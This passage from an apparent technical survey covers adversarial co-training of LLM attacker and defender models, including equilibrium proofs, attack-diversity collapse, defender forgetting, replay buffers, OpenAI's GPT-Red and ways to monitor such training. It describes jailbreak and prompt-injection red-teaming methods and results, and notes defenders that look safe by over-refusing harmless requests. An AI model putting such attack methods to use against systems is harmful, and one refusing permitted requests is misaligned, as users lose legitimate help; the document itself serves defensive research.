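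This swap makes the game non-zero-sum. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. Under the swapped criteria, the attacker gets no reward for gibberish, so it has to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless requests look harmful.

AdvGame also borrows from the methods that damp circling. The attacker learns from the better of the defender's two replies, so it trains against a slightly improved opponent, much as in optimistic updates. Moving averages of the two models generate all the training texts and are also the final models. Paulus and colleagues report a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means that the average keeps 95% of its old value at each update. Their printed formula instead gives 95% of the weight to the newest parameters, so the amount of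 smoothing is unclear.

Their tests on Qwen2.5-7B give attack success rates in percent:

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Current models write the texts | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| GRPO, averaged copies write the texts | 33.6 | 55.6 | 63.7 |

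Paulus and colleagues preferred DPO to GRPO, which they describe as unstable, with large fluctuations in reward and a defender that declined over time on validation data. But the table doesn't show that DPO itself caused the better results. GRPO used a judge that scored replies one at a time, which also made DPO much worse. When the current models wrote the texts, DPO did worse than GRPO on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. The averaged copies made the largest difference to DPO, but with GRPO they left the defender less safe than the untrained model on two of the three tests. This fits the algorithms' design, since DPO can learn from texts that another model wrote, while GRPO assumes that they come from a recent version of the model in training.

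Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, trained both sides with GRPO and report that every run was stable. The rewards fluctuated as the models adapted to each other and converged after around 500 steps. In the ablations, their evidence of stability is that the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests, which rules out a collapse into refusal but not large swings in safety. The runs stayed stable without the pre-trained attacker, the longer blocks or the separate normalisation, so none of these alone explains why the results differ from those of Paulus and colleagues. Other possible explanations are the judge, the detailed scoring rules, and AdvGRPO's use of small adapter weights instead of full retraining. Paulus and colleagues also say that better settings or rewards might improve GRPO. Even in AdvGRPO's stable runs, the attacks became less diverse.

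The two defenders are difficult to compare directly because the laboratories measured them differently. On XSTest, the same model, before adversarial training, answered 95.6% of harmless requests in AdvGRPO's evaluation and 82.4% in AdvGame's. After training, AdvGRPO's best defender answered 93.6%, a drop of 2.0 points, and AdvGame's answered 81.2%, a drop of 1.2 points.

### What the equilibrium theorem proves

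Liu and colleagues also prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the game behind Self-RedTeam, the defender responds safely to every prompt. An unsafe response scores $-1$ and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The defender maximises the score and the attacker minimises it. They assume that a plain refusal scores zero, because it is safe but unhelpful.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the score at equilibrium could be no higher than $-1$. But the defender could raise the score to zero by refusing everything, so its strategy was not a best response.

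This argument treats the response to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their replies. Suppose that for some prompt a safe reply scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −1, and the defender replies unsafely 40% of the time. Its average score is then 0.2. If the attacker is already sending another prompt that holds the defender to zero, it gains nothing by switching to this one, so the pair can be at equilibrium despite the unsafe replies. A defender that refuses everything can also be at equilibrium, if the attacker always sends a prompt on which no reply scores above zero.

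Wen and colleagues close the first gap, and largely the second, by requiring the defender to give a best response to every prompt separately, a condition called subgame perfection. An unsafe reply then has probability zero, because the defender could do better by refusing. But this version no longer depends on the attacker. It reduces to the claim that a defender with the highest possible score on every prompt is safe, which follows almost directly from how the reward defines safety.

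Neither theorem shows that training reaches such a point, and Liu and colleagues say that their result describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee convergence to one. In the product game, for example, simultaneous updates move away from the saddle point at $(0,0)$. The models that Liu and colleagues trained had not reached a fully safe equilibrium. The defender won nearly every exchange on harmfulness during training, but their 14-billion-parameter model still gave harmful replies to 37.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, down from 74.2%.

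AdvGame also has an equilibrium result, in which the KL penalties make the solution unique. The proof assumes that each side can choose the probability of every text independently, which a neural network can't do. The equilibrium defender also uses the original request and whether it was harmful, while the real defender receives only the attacker's version and has to infer the rest.

### Freezing one side

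Yang and colleagues ran CoDeL for ten rounds with both sides changing, and then with each side frozen in turn. Their attacker is a tree search that uses a language model to propose planted instructions. It has no trained weights of its own, but it records which branches have worked, so it too carries information from round to round.

The attack success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2% when both the attacker and the defender changed. Against a fixed set of attacks, it fell much faster, from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds, and then changed little. When only the attacker changed, the rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. The search could therefore find better attacks against a fixed defender, which makes it less likely that the rate fell in the first run simply because the attacker was weak.

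The fall was faster against fixed attacks because the defender kept facing the same ones, so it does not show that the training was better. When both final defenders were tested on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the one trained on fixed attacks and 4.2% of the time against the one trained against a changing attacker.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. A defender trained only on fixed attacks quickly learned to avoid harmful replies to almost all of them, but did worse than the self-play defender on most later tests. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept a high success rate, but only about 60% of its rewrites still matched the intent of the original request, so some of its success may have come from changing the request.

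The table compares defenders trained against a fixed attacker with defenders trained against a changing one. Self-RedTeam and CoDeL used a set of existing attacks as the fixed attacker, while AdvGame and MAGIC used a model that did not learn to attack better. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| System | Test | Fixed attacker | Changing attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | WildJailbreak | 51.4 | 27.2 |
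| Self-RedTeam with supervised examples | WildJailbreak | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| AdvGame | WildJailbreak | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| CoDeL | AgentDojo | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| MAGIC | WildJailbreak | 12.7 | 19.8 |

The supervised examples in the second row are ordinary helpful conversations, which Liu and colleagues mixed in to preserve the quality of the defender's answers. Adding them to self-play raised the defender's win rate against GPT-4o on everyday instructions from 21.0% to 38.1%, but lowered its safety on WildJailbreak by 10 points.

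MAGIC is the exception, because its defender was safer when the attacker was fixed. But that defender also answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 94.5% for the one trained against a changing attacker, and did worse on everyday instructions. Some of its apparent safety probably came from refusing more often. A changing attacker therefore seems to help, but in MAGIC it led to fewer needless refusals rather than fewer successful attacks.

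Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attackers improved at first, the defenders adapted, and the results then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as an equilibrium. Any such equilibrium covered at most the attacks that this attacker could find. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack not used in training, still succeeded on 54.7% of HarmBench requests against the final defender, compared with 75.0% against the original model.

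## Attackers that repeat themselves and defenders that forget

When an attacker's success rate falls during co-training, the defender may have become more robust, or the attacker may have become worse. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that the attacker became worse in MAGIC, a system by Wen and colleagues. Between steps 150 and 300 of training, the attacker's success rate fell from 7.7% to 3.8% against MAGIC's own defender, and its average success rate against four models it had never trained against fell from 43.9% to 14.3%. An untrained attacker averaged 33.5% against those four models. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to the attacker settling on a few attacks.

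A defender trained only on the latest attacks may lose its resistance to earlier ones. Its training loss will not show this because the earlier attacks are no longer in the data. Images from the first round still fooled Hamm and Mehra's MNIST classifier after 80 rounds of retraining.

Together, the two failures can produce a cycle. Suppose there are two kinds of attack, A and B, and the attacker writes only the kind that currently works better. A round of training on A cuts A's success rate to 5%, but the defender gets no practice on B, and B's success rate climbs back to 60%. The attacker switches to B, the next round swaps the two rates, and the process repeats. If the defender is tested just after each update, and only on that round's attacks, the measured success rate is always 5%, even though the other kind of attack would succeed 60% of the time.

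In this example, a change on either side would end the cycle. The attacker could keep writing both kinds of attack, or the defender could also train on stored attacks, as in fictitious play. Either way, the defender would train on both kinds.

### Three runs in which the attacks became more alike

Tava measured the attacker's side of this problem in the first of two studies from November 2026. The attacker was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was the smaller Phi-4-mini. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A judge model marked each attack as a success or a failure, and this mark was the attacker's only reward. After every two attacker updates, the defender received one DPO update, which trained it to give a short refusal instead of the harmful answer the attack had produced.

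Besides the clipping and warm-up, Tava limited each update to 512 attacks and used a fixed divisor in the loss to remove a known bias towards long texts. These precautions make it less likely that a problem with the optimiser caused the results.

The main measure was attack diversity retention (ADR). A separate model turns each attack into a vector, and $d_b(u)$ is the average cosine distance between the attacks written for request $b$ after $u$ attacker updates. ADR compares the total over all requests with that of the untrained attacker:

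$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were at the start. Tava counted a value below 0.75 as a clear reduction only if the 95% interval was also below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. All three runs met this criterion after 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates. The last column of the table gives the share of 26 test requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original, untrained defender.

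| Run | ADR (95% interval) | ADR after matching for length | First attack succeeds, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 | 4%, 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 | 0%, 77% |

The attacker's median success rate against the defender learning alongside it also rose, from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three, so the run would have seemed to be going well to anyone watching only the attacker's reward.

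Diversity fell unevenly. ADR rose to 1.41 after one update in the first run and to 1.66 after two in the second. Later in the first run, it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again, so a single checkpoint can be misleading.

Counting strategies would have missed some of the loss of diversity. The first and third runs lost the same amount of diversity, but by the end of the first, 79% of successful attacks used the same broad strategy, while in the third, four strategies each accounted for between 17% and 32%. Tava reanalysed the runs and found that in one of them the mix of strategies had become more even, while attacks that shared both a strategy and a request had become much more alike.

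Length accounts for part of the fall in ADR. Longer attacks tend to be closer together even before training, and by the last update the average attack was between 1.2 and 2.1 times its original length. Among attacks of similar length, diversity falls less, but it still falls in every run. The intervals in the table are also somewhat optimistic, because Tava decided when to stop training after seeing that all three runs had fallen below 0.75.

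### Why a reward for success alone is the main suspect

The first study could not show whether the changing defender caused the narrowing. In the second, Tava compared three runs with the same random seed. One repeated the co-training, one kept the defender frozen, and one halved the attacker's learning rate while the defender continued to learn. The table shows what share of all test attacks succeeded, again with the untrained defender as the target.

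| Measure | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Success rate at iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Success rate at iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The attacks became less diverse even when the defender never changed, so this failure does not require a changing defender. Tava also ruled out the cap of 512 attacks per update as a cause, because the selected attacks were as diverse as the full set.

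The reward is the most likely remaining cause, because a successful attack earns the same reward whether it is new or a copy of an old one. From the first iteration onwards, successful attacks were also more alike than attacks as a whole, with a smaller average distance between them in all 72 updates of the first study. In the second study, an attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. Training on success therefore favours a narrower set of attacks with each update.

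A small advantage can compound quickly. Suppose one style makes up 10% of the attacks, and each update multiplies its odds by 1.3. After 24 updates it makes up 98%. If halving the learning rate halves each change in the log-odds, the style reaches 72% after the same number of updates. Tava's runs followed a similar pattern. In the last four iterations, the most common four-word opening appeared in 83% to 88% of the co-trained attacker's texts, compared with 62% to 77% when the learning rate was halved.

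The KL penalty counteracts this, but only weakly at a weight of 0.005. If two attacks are equally likely under the base model and one has a success rate 10 percentage points higher, an idealised attacker like the one in DuoGuard's theorem would be $e^{0.1/0.005}$, or about 485 million, times as likely to generate that one as the other.

In the half-rate run, smaller steps seem to have mostly delayed the narrowing. At iteration 12 its attacks were as diverse as at the start, but few of them worked. When Tava compared checkpoints with success rates between 50% and 60%, ADR averaged 0.71 at half the learning rate, 0.87 with normal co-training and 0.64 with a frozen defender. By this comparison, smaller steps did not preserve more diversity at similar success rates. Very large updates were not the main cause of the narrowing, because the half-rate run had none before its ADR fell below 0.75.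 Its ADR stayed close to 0.70 over the last four iterations, so it is unclear whether further training would have narrowed the attacks more. Adjusting for length also removes about half of the run's loss of diversity.

Each setting was run only once, so chance could account for some of these differences. The co-trained and frozen-defender runs had identical settings until the first defender update, after iteration 2, but by then their ADR values were already 0.915 and 1.074.

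Tava concludes that defender updates delayed the narrowing by about six iterations, from 10 to 16. The first study makes this doubtful, because ADR in its three co-trained runs, which used the same setup with different seeds, first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11, almost as early as in the frozen-defender run. Their average ADR at update 12 was about 0.72, so the frozen-defender run was still narrower at that stage, but by 0.22 instead of 0.40.

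The evidence against the reward is also indirect. Tava did not change the reward or measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the three earlier runs, a strategy's share among successful attacks poorly predicted whether the attacker would use it more in the next iteration. A direct test would add a reward for diversity and leave everything else unchanged.

### When more attacks teach less

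Repeated attacks also make the defender's training loss misleadingly low. In Tava's co-trained run, this loss fell from 0.62 in the first round to between 0.02 and 0.06 in the last two, but 57% to 65% of the attacker's new texts succeeded against the current defender over the last four iterations. Attacks with the most common opening succeeded slightly more often than the rest, so the defender had not learned to resist even the pattern it saw most. Each defender update took only about 12 optimiser steps, and longer training might have helped.

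A large collection of attacks can therefore contain little variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reported in November that training on more prompt-injection attacks had left AI agents easier to hijack. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in content that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. Zorz suggests this happened because a larger collection may consist mostly of the same attack repeated.

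Repetition could do harm as well as waste effort. Suppose a developer has 1,000 varied attacks and enough computation to train on 1,000 examples. If an automated attacker adds 9,000 versions of a single attack and the developer samples at random from all 10,000, the defender trains on only about 100 of the varied attacks and about 900 versions of the single one.

Removing texts with similar wording may not solve this. Tava also compared attacks by the three-word sequences they shared, and by that measure the attacks stayed almost as varied as at the start. The attacker had learned to write the same kind of attack in new words.

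### Rewarding variety and replaying old attacks

Developers of automated red teaming, which uses models to search for other models' failures, knew about this problem earlier. OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) rewarded attacks that differed from past attempts, and applied their method to both prompt injections and jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues object that an attacker can earn a reward for new text by rephrasing an old strategy, as one would expect from Tava's comparison of wording.

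Their system, DACE, instead rewards new strategies. It sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, which makes 120 cells. Let $p$ be the distribution of attacks over the cells, and let $H(p)$ be its entropy, which is highest when all the cells are equally common. Yu and colleagues define strategy collapse as

$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120}<\tau$$

for some chosen threshold $\tau$. Their measure of forgetting uses the attacks that succeeded at an earlier step $t_0$, and compares each attack's success rate at that step with its rate at a later step $t$:

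$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

The defender counts as forgetful if $F$ exceeds a small positive tolerance. This definition misses cases where the defender learns to resist an attack and then loses that resistance between the two steps being compared. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time at step 100, training cuts this to 5% by step 150, and it returns to 90% by step 300. The defender has lost everything it learned about that attack, but $F(100,300)$ is zero. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues report the later success rate itself, which avoids this problem.

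The diversity reward depends on how much an attack would raise the entropy of the stored collection, compared with the best possible choice of cell. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the collection and $x_b$ is a hypothetical attack in cell $b$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{H(p_{\mathcal{A}\cup\{x\}})-H(p_{\mathcal{A}})}{\max_b\big[H(p_{\mathcal{A}\cup\{x_b\}})-H(p_{\mathcal{A}})\big]}\right)$$

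In a grid whose three cells contain 8, 2 and 0 attacks, a new attack earns 1 in the empty cell, 0.33 in the cell with 2 and nothing in the cell with 8. One more attack barely changes the entropy of a large collection, so dividing each entropy gain by the largest possible gain keeps the reward from fading during training. DACE halves the reward if the attack fails, which still leaves some incentive to explore.

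The attacker labels each of its attacks with a cell, so it could cheat by choosing a rare cell that the attack doesn't belong in. Yu and colleagues used an independent classifier to check 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. The classifier agreed with the attacker's label 94% to 96% of the time, and agreement did not decline as training went on.

To prevent forgetting, DACE trains the defender on 64 new attacks and 32 stored ones at each step. Every stored attack has a count $s$ of successes and a count $f$ of failures, from which DACE estimates the probability that it still works:

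$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new entry starts with one success, so its estimate is 0.67. If the defender resists it once, the estimate falls to 0.5. For each attack, DACE draws a random value from a distribution around the estimate, then replays the attacks with the highest values. The distribution is wider when an attack has had few trials. This method, called Thompson sampling, favours dangerous attacks but sometimes retests uncertain ones. DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9 in each round, so that old results matter less as the defender changes.

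DACE deletes an attack after more than two trials if the estimate is below 0.45. This saves space, but it removes attacks that the defender currently resists, which are the ones it could later forget. The attacker then has to find them again.

Yu and colleagues removed one component at a time to test whether the remedies address different failures. The table gives the results as percentages, and the last column shows how often attacks stored around step 100 succeeded when replayed against the final defender of the same run.

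| Version | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Grid cells covered at step 300 | Old attacks that still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 6.8 | 100 | 7.3 |
| No diversity reward | 15.0 | 34.7 | 9.4 |
| No replay | 16.0 | 99.1 | 24.5 |
| Attacker not trained on examples first | 30.1 | 95.0 | 9.7 |

Without the diversity reward, the attacker collapsed, but the defender still resisted most old attacks. Without replay, the attacks were varied, but old ones worked again much more often. Varied attacks alone were therefore not enough to keep the defender resistant to old ones, unlike in the example with attacks A and B. The comparison somewhat favours replay, because a defender with a replay pool may have trained on the same attacks used in the test. It is therefore better evidence that the defender resists particular attacks it has trained on than that it resists others like them.

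An attacker can also cover many cells but use them unevenly. In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacker covered 88% of the grid and MAGIC's covered 46%, but the entropies of their attacks across cells were 3.46 and 3.38. Attacks spread equally over about 32 and 29 cells would have the same entropies, so DACE's attacker reached many more cells without spreading its attacks much more evenly.

The extra variety did not make the attacks weaker. The success rate of DACE's attacker on the four unfamiliar models rose from 63.5% to 67.7% between steps 150 and 300, while that of MAGIC's attacker fell. When used in an AutoDAN-Turbo search against GPT-5.5, DACE's attacker succeeded on 20.9% of requests, compared with 12.8% for MAGIC's attacker and 10.0% for an untrained one.

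DACE's defender also did better than MAGIC's on most tests, but the size of the advantage depends on the judge. With the judge that supplied the training reward, DACE scored the 6.8% shown in the table and MAGIC scored 19.8%. With GPT-4o, which played no part in training, the scores were 25.7% and 26.2%. With a third judge, WildGuard, they were 25.7% and 46.7%. Over three seeds, the difference under the training judge was far larger than the variation between runs, so the choice of judge is a bigger concern than chance. The ablations have only one seed each and use the training judge, so their exact differences are less certain.

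DACE's attacks are single messages. When Yu and colleagues tested the defender with multi-turn conversations, 79.1% of requests succeeded under at least one of ten strategies, compared with 85.4% for MAGIC.

### A population of defenders

A second way to keep an attacker varied is to give it many different opponents. The idea predates its large-scale use. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) name a 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, built on games between several language models, as one of the closest predecessors of their own. Yu and colleagues cite AdvEvo-MARL, a 2025 method that extends co-training to populations of agents. OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning in 2025 to find prompt injection attacks on its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

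OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker model, against a population of defenders that were learning at the same time. In a typical exercise, a defender uses tools to work on an ordinary task, and GPT-Red can change one tool result or a few unprivileged files. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack, but only the final attack counts. It earns a reward only if that attack follows the rules of the exercise and achieves a set goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. The defender's reward depends on both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it cannot succeed by abandoning the task.

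For prompt injections, GPT-Red's reward depends on valid success, much like the reward in Tava's experiments. The pressure to vary attacks comes from the defenders. If there are three defenders, each with a different weakness, an attacker that always uses the same attack succeeds a third of the time, while one that finds each defender's weakness succeeds every time. The pressure disappears if a single attack works on all three, so the defenders need to be robust in different ways.

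Early experiments by Wallace and colleagues fit this reasoning. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When only the attacker learned, it became good against its training opponent but worse against others, and was also more likely to collapse. That agrees with the early narrowing in Tava's frozen-defender run. In another experiment, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks it found for one often failed on the others. So training against enough fixed opponents can also make attacks more varied. Most of this evidence is descriptive, and it doesn't show how much each added defender helps.

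Several other choices probably helped to keep training stable. Both sides started as capable reasoning models, so the attacker's first attempts had some chance of success. Automatic checks rejected invalid attacks, and mixing in ordinary training tasks preserved the attacker's general abilities. OpenAI used about as much computation for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models.

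The attacker's success rate still rose and fell during a smaller test run, as the attacker found new strategies and the defender learned to resist them. To check whether these swings were a cycle like the one between attacks A and B, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from different stages of the run against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, including the early ones, which would not happen if the attacker were only returning to old strategies. The defender's robustness on separate tests also rose fairly steadily.

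OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *GPT-Red*, reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. Part of this lead comes from being able to test draft attacks on the defender. With a single attempt, GPT-5.5, which did not have GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the humans, and it did much better when it could query the defender.

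OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. How robust GPT-5.6 appears depends on the test:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red, with new attempts in the competition's scenarios | under 4% |
| A class of attacks that an early GPT-Red discovered | 4.1%, down from 94.8% for GPT-5.1 |
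| Strong attacks and kinds of task held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The last row is the hardest test of whether the training carries over to new attacks, because GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and was tested on the stronger half. The model learned to resist more than the attacks it trained on, but some held-out attacks still worked often. OpenAI also says that the model kept its normal capabilities and did not become safer simply by refusing more.

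The 0.05% figure is less informative than it looks because GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and learned to exploit their particular weaknesses. Some of its failures against GPT-5.6 may only mean that it had not yet adapted. The competition's scenarios are a fairer test, since GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. A new attacker trained directly against GPT-5.6 would be an even harder test.

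## Monitoring two models that change together

In ordinary training, a falling loss on held-out data means that the model is improving. In a min-max game, each model's loss also depends on an opponent that keeps changing, so its loss alone doesn't show whether it is improving. If an attacker's success rate stays at 30% for a thousand updates, the two models may be improving at the same pace, repeating a cycle, or learning nothing.

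A GAN's losses don't reliably show whether training has converged. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, trained a GAN on points arranged in a ring of clusters. When training converged, the discriminator's loss fell and the generator's rose before both levelled off. The curves looked similar to these when the generator collapsed to a few clusters and when training diverged. The diverging run even had a much lower average loss than the converging one.

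### Testing saved attackers against saved defenders

A more reliable check is to save both models at several stages and test every saved attacker against every saved defender. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for two invented runs. Each defender has just trained on attacks from the attacker with the same number. In both runs, a new attacker succeeds 60% of the time against the previous defender and 5% once the defender has trained on its attacks, so the two runs have identical training curves.

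| | Progress: defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Cycle: defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| Attacker 2 | 60 | 5 | 3 | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| Attacker 3 | 80 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 5 |

Each row shows one attacker, and the columns show the defenders it faced. In the run with progress, the attacker's success rises down every column and falls along every row. In the cycle, attacker 3 does no better than attacker 1 against any defender, and defender 2 no longer resists attacker 1. If neither side were learning, all nine figures would be about the same.

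Evenly spaced checkpoints can hide cycling. If the cycling run had saved only stages 1 and 3, all four figures would be 5% and the run would look stalled. Saving checkpoints at uneven intervals makes this less likely.

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on a system that trains an attacker and a tool-using agent together. The attacker invents whole tasks, including the tools and what they return. Both sides improved a great deal. Against the original agent, the first attacker succeeded 55.8% of the time and the last attacker 92.6%. Against the last agent, the last attacker succeeded only 49.8% of the time. Comparing only the first attacker and agent with the last pair, 55.8% against 49.8%, would hide both improvements. Later attackers did better against every agent, and later agents did better against every attacker, which rules out a cycle between the stages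 tested.

Reading the attacks can also provide evidence that the two models are not cycling. In the trial run of GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues saw simple attacks early on, such as fake system messages. More complex attacks, such as text imitating the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later. If the models had been cycling, the early attacks would have come back.

The method goes back to *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018), which tested 20 generators against 20 discriminators from different stages of a single GAN run. The paper also tried a chess-style rating system to avoid playing all 400 matches. The ratings still tracked the generator's improvement when matches between distant stages were left out, whereas the plain average of wins did not. But a rating gives each model a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which an attacker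 beats every second defender, and the full table of results is safer when cycling is a concern.

Ratings and win rates also depend on which models are included. Wen and colleagues' table for MAGIC used 320 harmful requests and included only models from that run. Such a table can miss the kind of decline that Yu and colleagues later found in MAGIC's attacker, so it should also include a few outside opponents.

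### The duality gap

The table compares a model only with opponents that already exist. The duality gap instead measures how much the two sides could gain, in total, if each moved to its best response while the other stood still:

$$\mathrm{DG}(\theta,\phi)=\max_{\phi'}L(\theta,\phi')-\min_{\theta'}L(\theta',\phi)$$

The duality gap is zero at a saddle point and positive everywhere else. In the product game with both parameters between $-1$ and 1, the gap is $|\theta|+|\phi|$. If the parameters circle the saddle point at radius 1, the loss passes through zero, its value at the saddle point, four times per lap, but the gap stays between 1 and 1.41.

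In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (2018), Grnarova, Levy and colleagues estimated the gap by freezing both networks and training a copy of each against its frozen opponent for a fixed number of steps. They trained the GAN on one part of the data, trained the copies on another and computed the losses on a third, so that a copy could not gain by memorising its examples.

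In the unstable runs, the estimated gap oscillated widely or grew. When a GAN trained on MNIST got stuck producing only one kind of digit, the gap was flat but stayed above zero, so its value matters as well as its trend. In another run, the gap was small until about 40,000 steps and then rose as the generator collapsed, which would have been a reason to keep an earlier checkpoint.

The first term of the gap is useful alone. For a robust classifier, it is the worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to minimise. For a GAN, it measures the generator against the best discriminator the copy can find. Grnarova and colleagues found that this term had a correlation of at least 0.85 with FID for four kinds of GAN on CIFAR-10. For the one GAN without regularisation, the full gap had a correlation of only 0.32. They suspect that this GAN's discriminator was getting worse while its generator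 improved, and the full gap cannot separate the two changes.

Estimates of the gap are usually too small, because the copies rarely find the best response. A large estimate is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a small one is only weak evidence that training has succeeded. Sidheekh and colleagues found estimates close to zero even in runs that had collapsed or diverged. A copy that starts where its gradient is zero doesn't move, so it adds nothing to the estimate.

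The loss $\theta\delta^2$ from the discussion of Danskin's theorem is an example. At $\theta=0.05$ and $\delta=0$, the estimated gap is zero but the true gap is 0.05. To address this, Sidheekh and colleagues add a little noise to each copy's parameters before training it. Starting from $\delta=0.01$ with a step size of 0.1, the attacker's copy grows by 1% per step and reaches $\delta=1$ after about 463 steps. After 200 steps, however, it has found less than 1% of the true gap, so the copies need enough steps as well as noise. Sidheekh and colleagues found that fewer than 200 steps were enough on the ring, and they used 400 on images.

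Small noise can't help if the best response is far away. In the earlier example $uv+2v^2$, with the defender at $u=-0.5$ and the attacker stuck at $v=0.5$, a slightly displaced copy of the attacker returns to $v=0.5$, so the estimated gap is zero although the true gap is 0.5. The estimate therefore needs restarts from distant points, as does the first-order stationary condition.

A positive gap doesn't always mean that training has gone wrong either. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) argues that the plain and noisy estimates both assume that a good run ends at a Nash equilibrium, which may not happen on high-dimensional data. In the earlier example $(x-y)^2$, which has no saddle point, the gap never falls below 0.25.

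Estimating the gap from saved checkpoints takes less computation, and Grnarova and colleagues also tried this. In the table's cycling run, the strongest saved attacker succeeds 60% of the time against defender 3, while attacker 3 succeeds 5% of the time against the best saved defender, so the estimated gap is 55 percentage points. In the run with progress, the estimate is zero, which is too low because the next attacker would again succeed about 60% of the time. Sidheekh and colleagues likewise object that the worst opponent may never have occurred during training.

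### Tests for particular failures

Cheaper tests can check for one failure at a time. Each of them holds something fixed.

| Question | Measurement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is the attacker learning? | Its success against a frozen defender | A weak defender soon fails every time |
| Is the defender forgetting? | Success of a fixed set of old attacks | The defender may have trained on the same attacks |
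| Has the defender overfitted to a one-step attack? | Accuracy under a stronger attack on a small sample | Too few or too small steps can miss the collapse |
| Is the defender winning by refusing? | Share of harmless requests it answers | One set of requests may be too easy |

Tava scored every attacker against the original, untrained defender, so that a change in the score could only come from the attacker. In Tava's first study, the chance that at least one of eight attacks would succeed rose from 15–23% to 100% in all three runs. That measure could rise no further, but the success rate of the first attack alone still could, because it ended between 58% and 81%.

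Fixed attacks give every defender the same test, but they can't show what an attacker would find by learning from the defender's replies. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a security benchmark for language-model agents, makes this distinction explicitly. Fixed attacks also become too easy to resist. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations. A saturated set no longer measures progress, but it is still good for detecting forgetting, because any rise in the attacks' success rate warns that the defender may have lost robustness it once had.

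Catastrophic overfitting can destroy robustness within about 75 batches, so checking once per epoch may be too late. Checking every 100 batches, with ten PGD steps on 200 images, adds about 8% to the compute needed for one-step training on CIFAR-10. With 200 images, the standard error of the robust accuracy estimate is about 3.5 percentage points, far smaller than the drop in the collapse described earlier.

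To detect a defender that beats the attacker by refusing every request, Bullwinkel and colleagues plotted three curves during co-training: the attacker's reward, the defender's safety on harmful requests, and its helpfulness on harmless ones. The first two largely mirror each other, so only the helpfulness curve can distinguish such a defender from a robust one.

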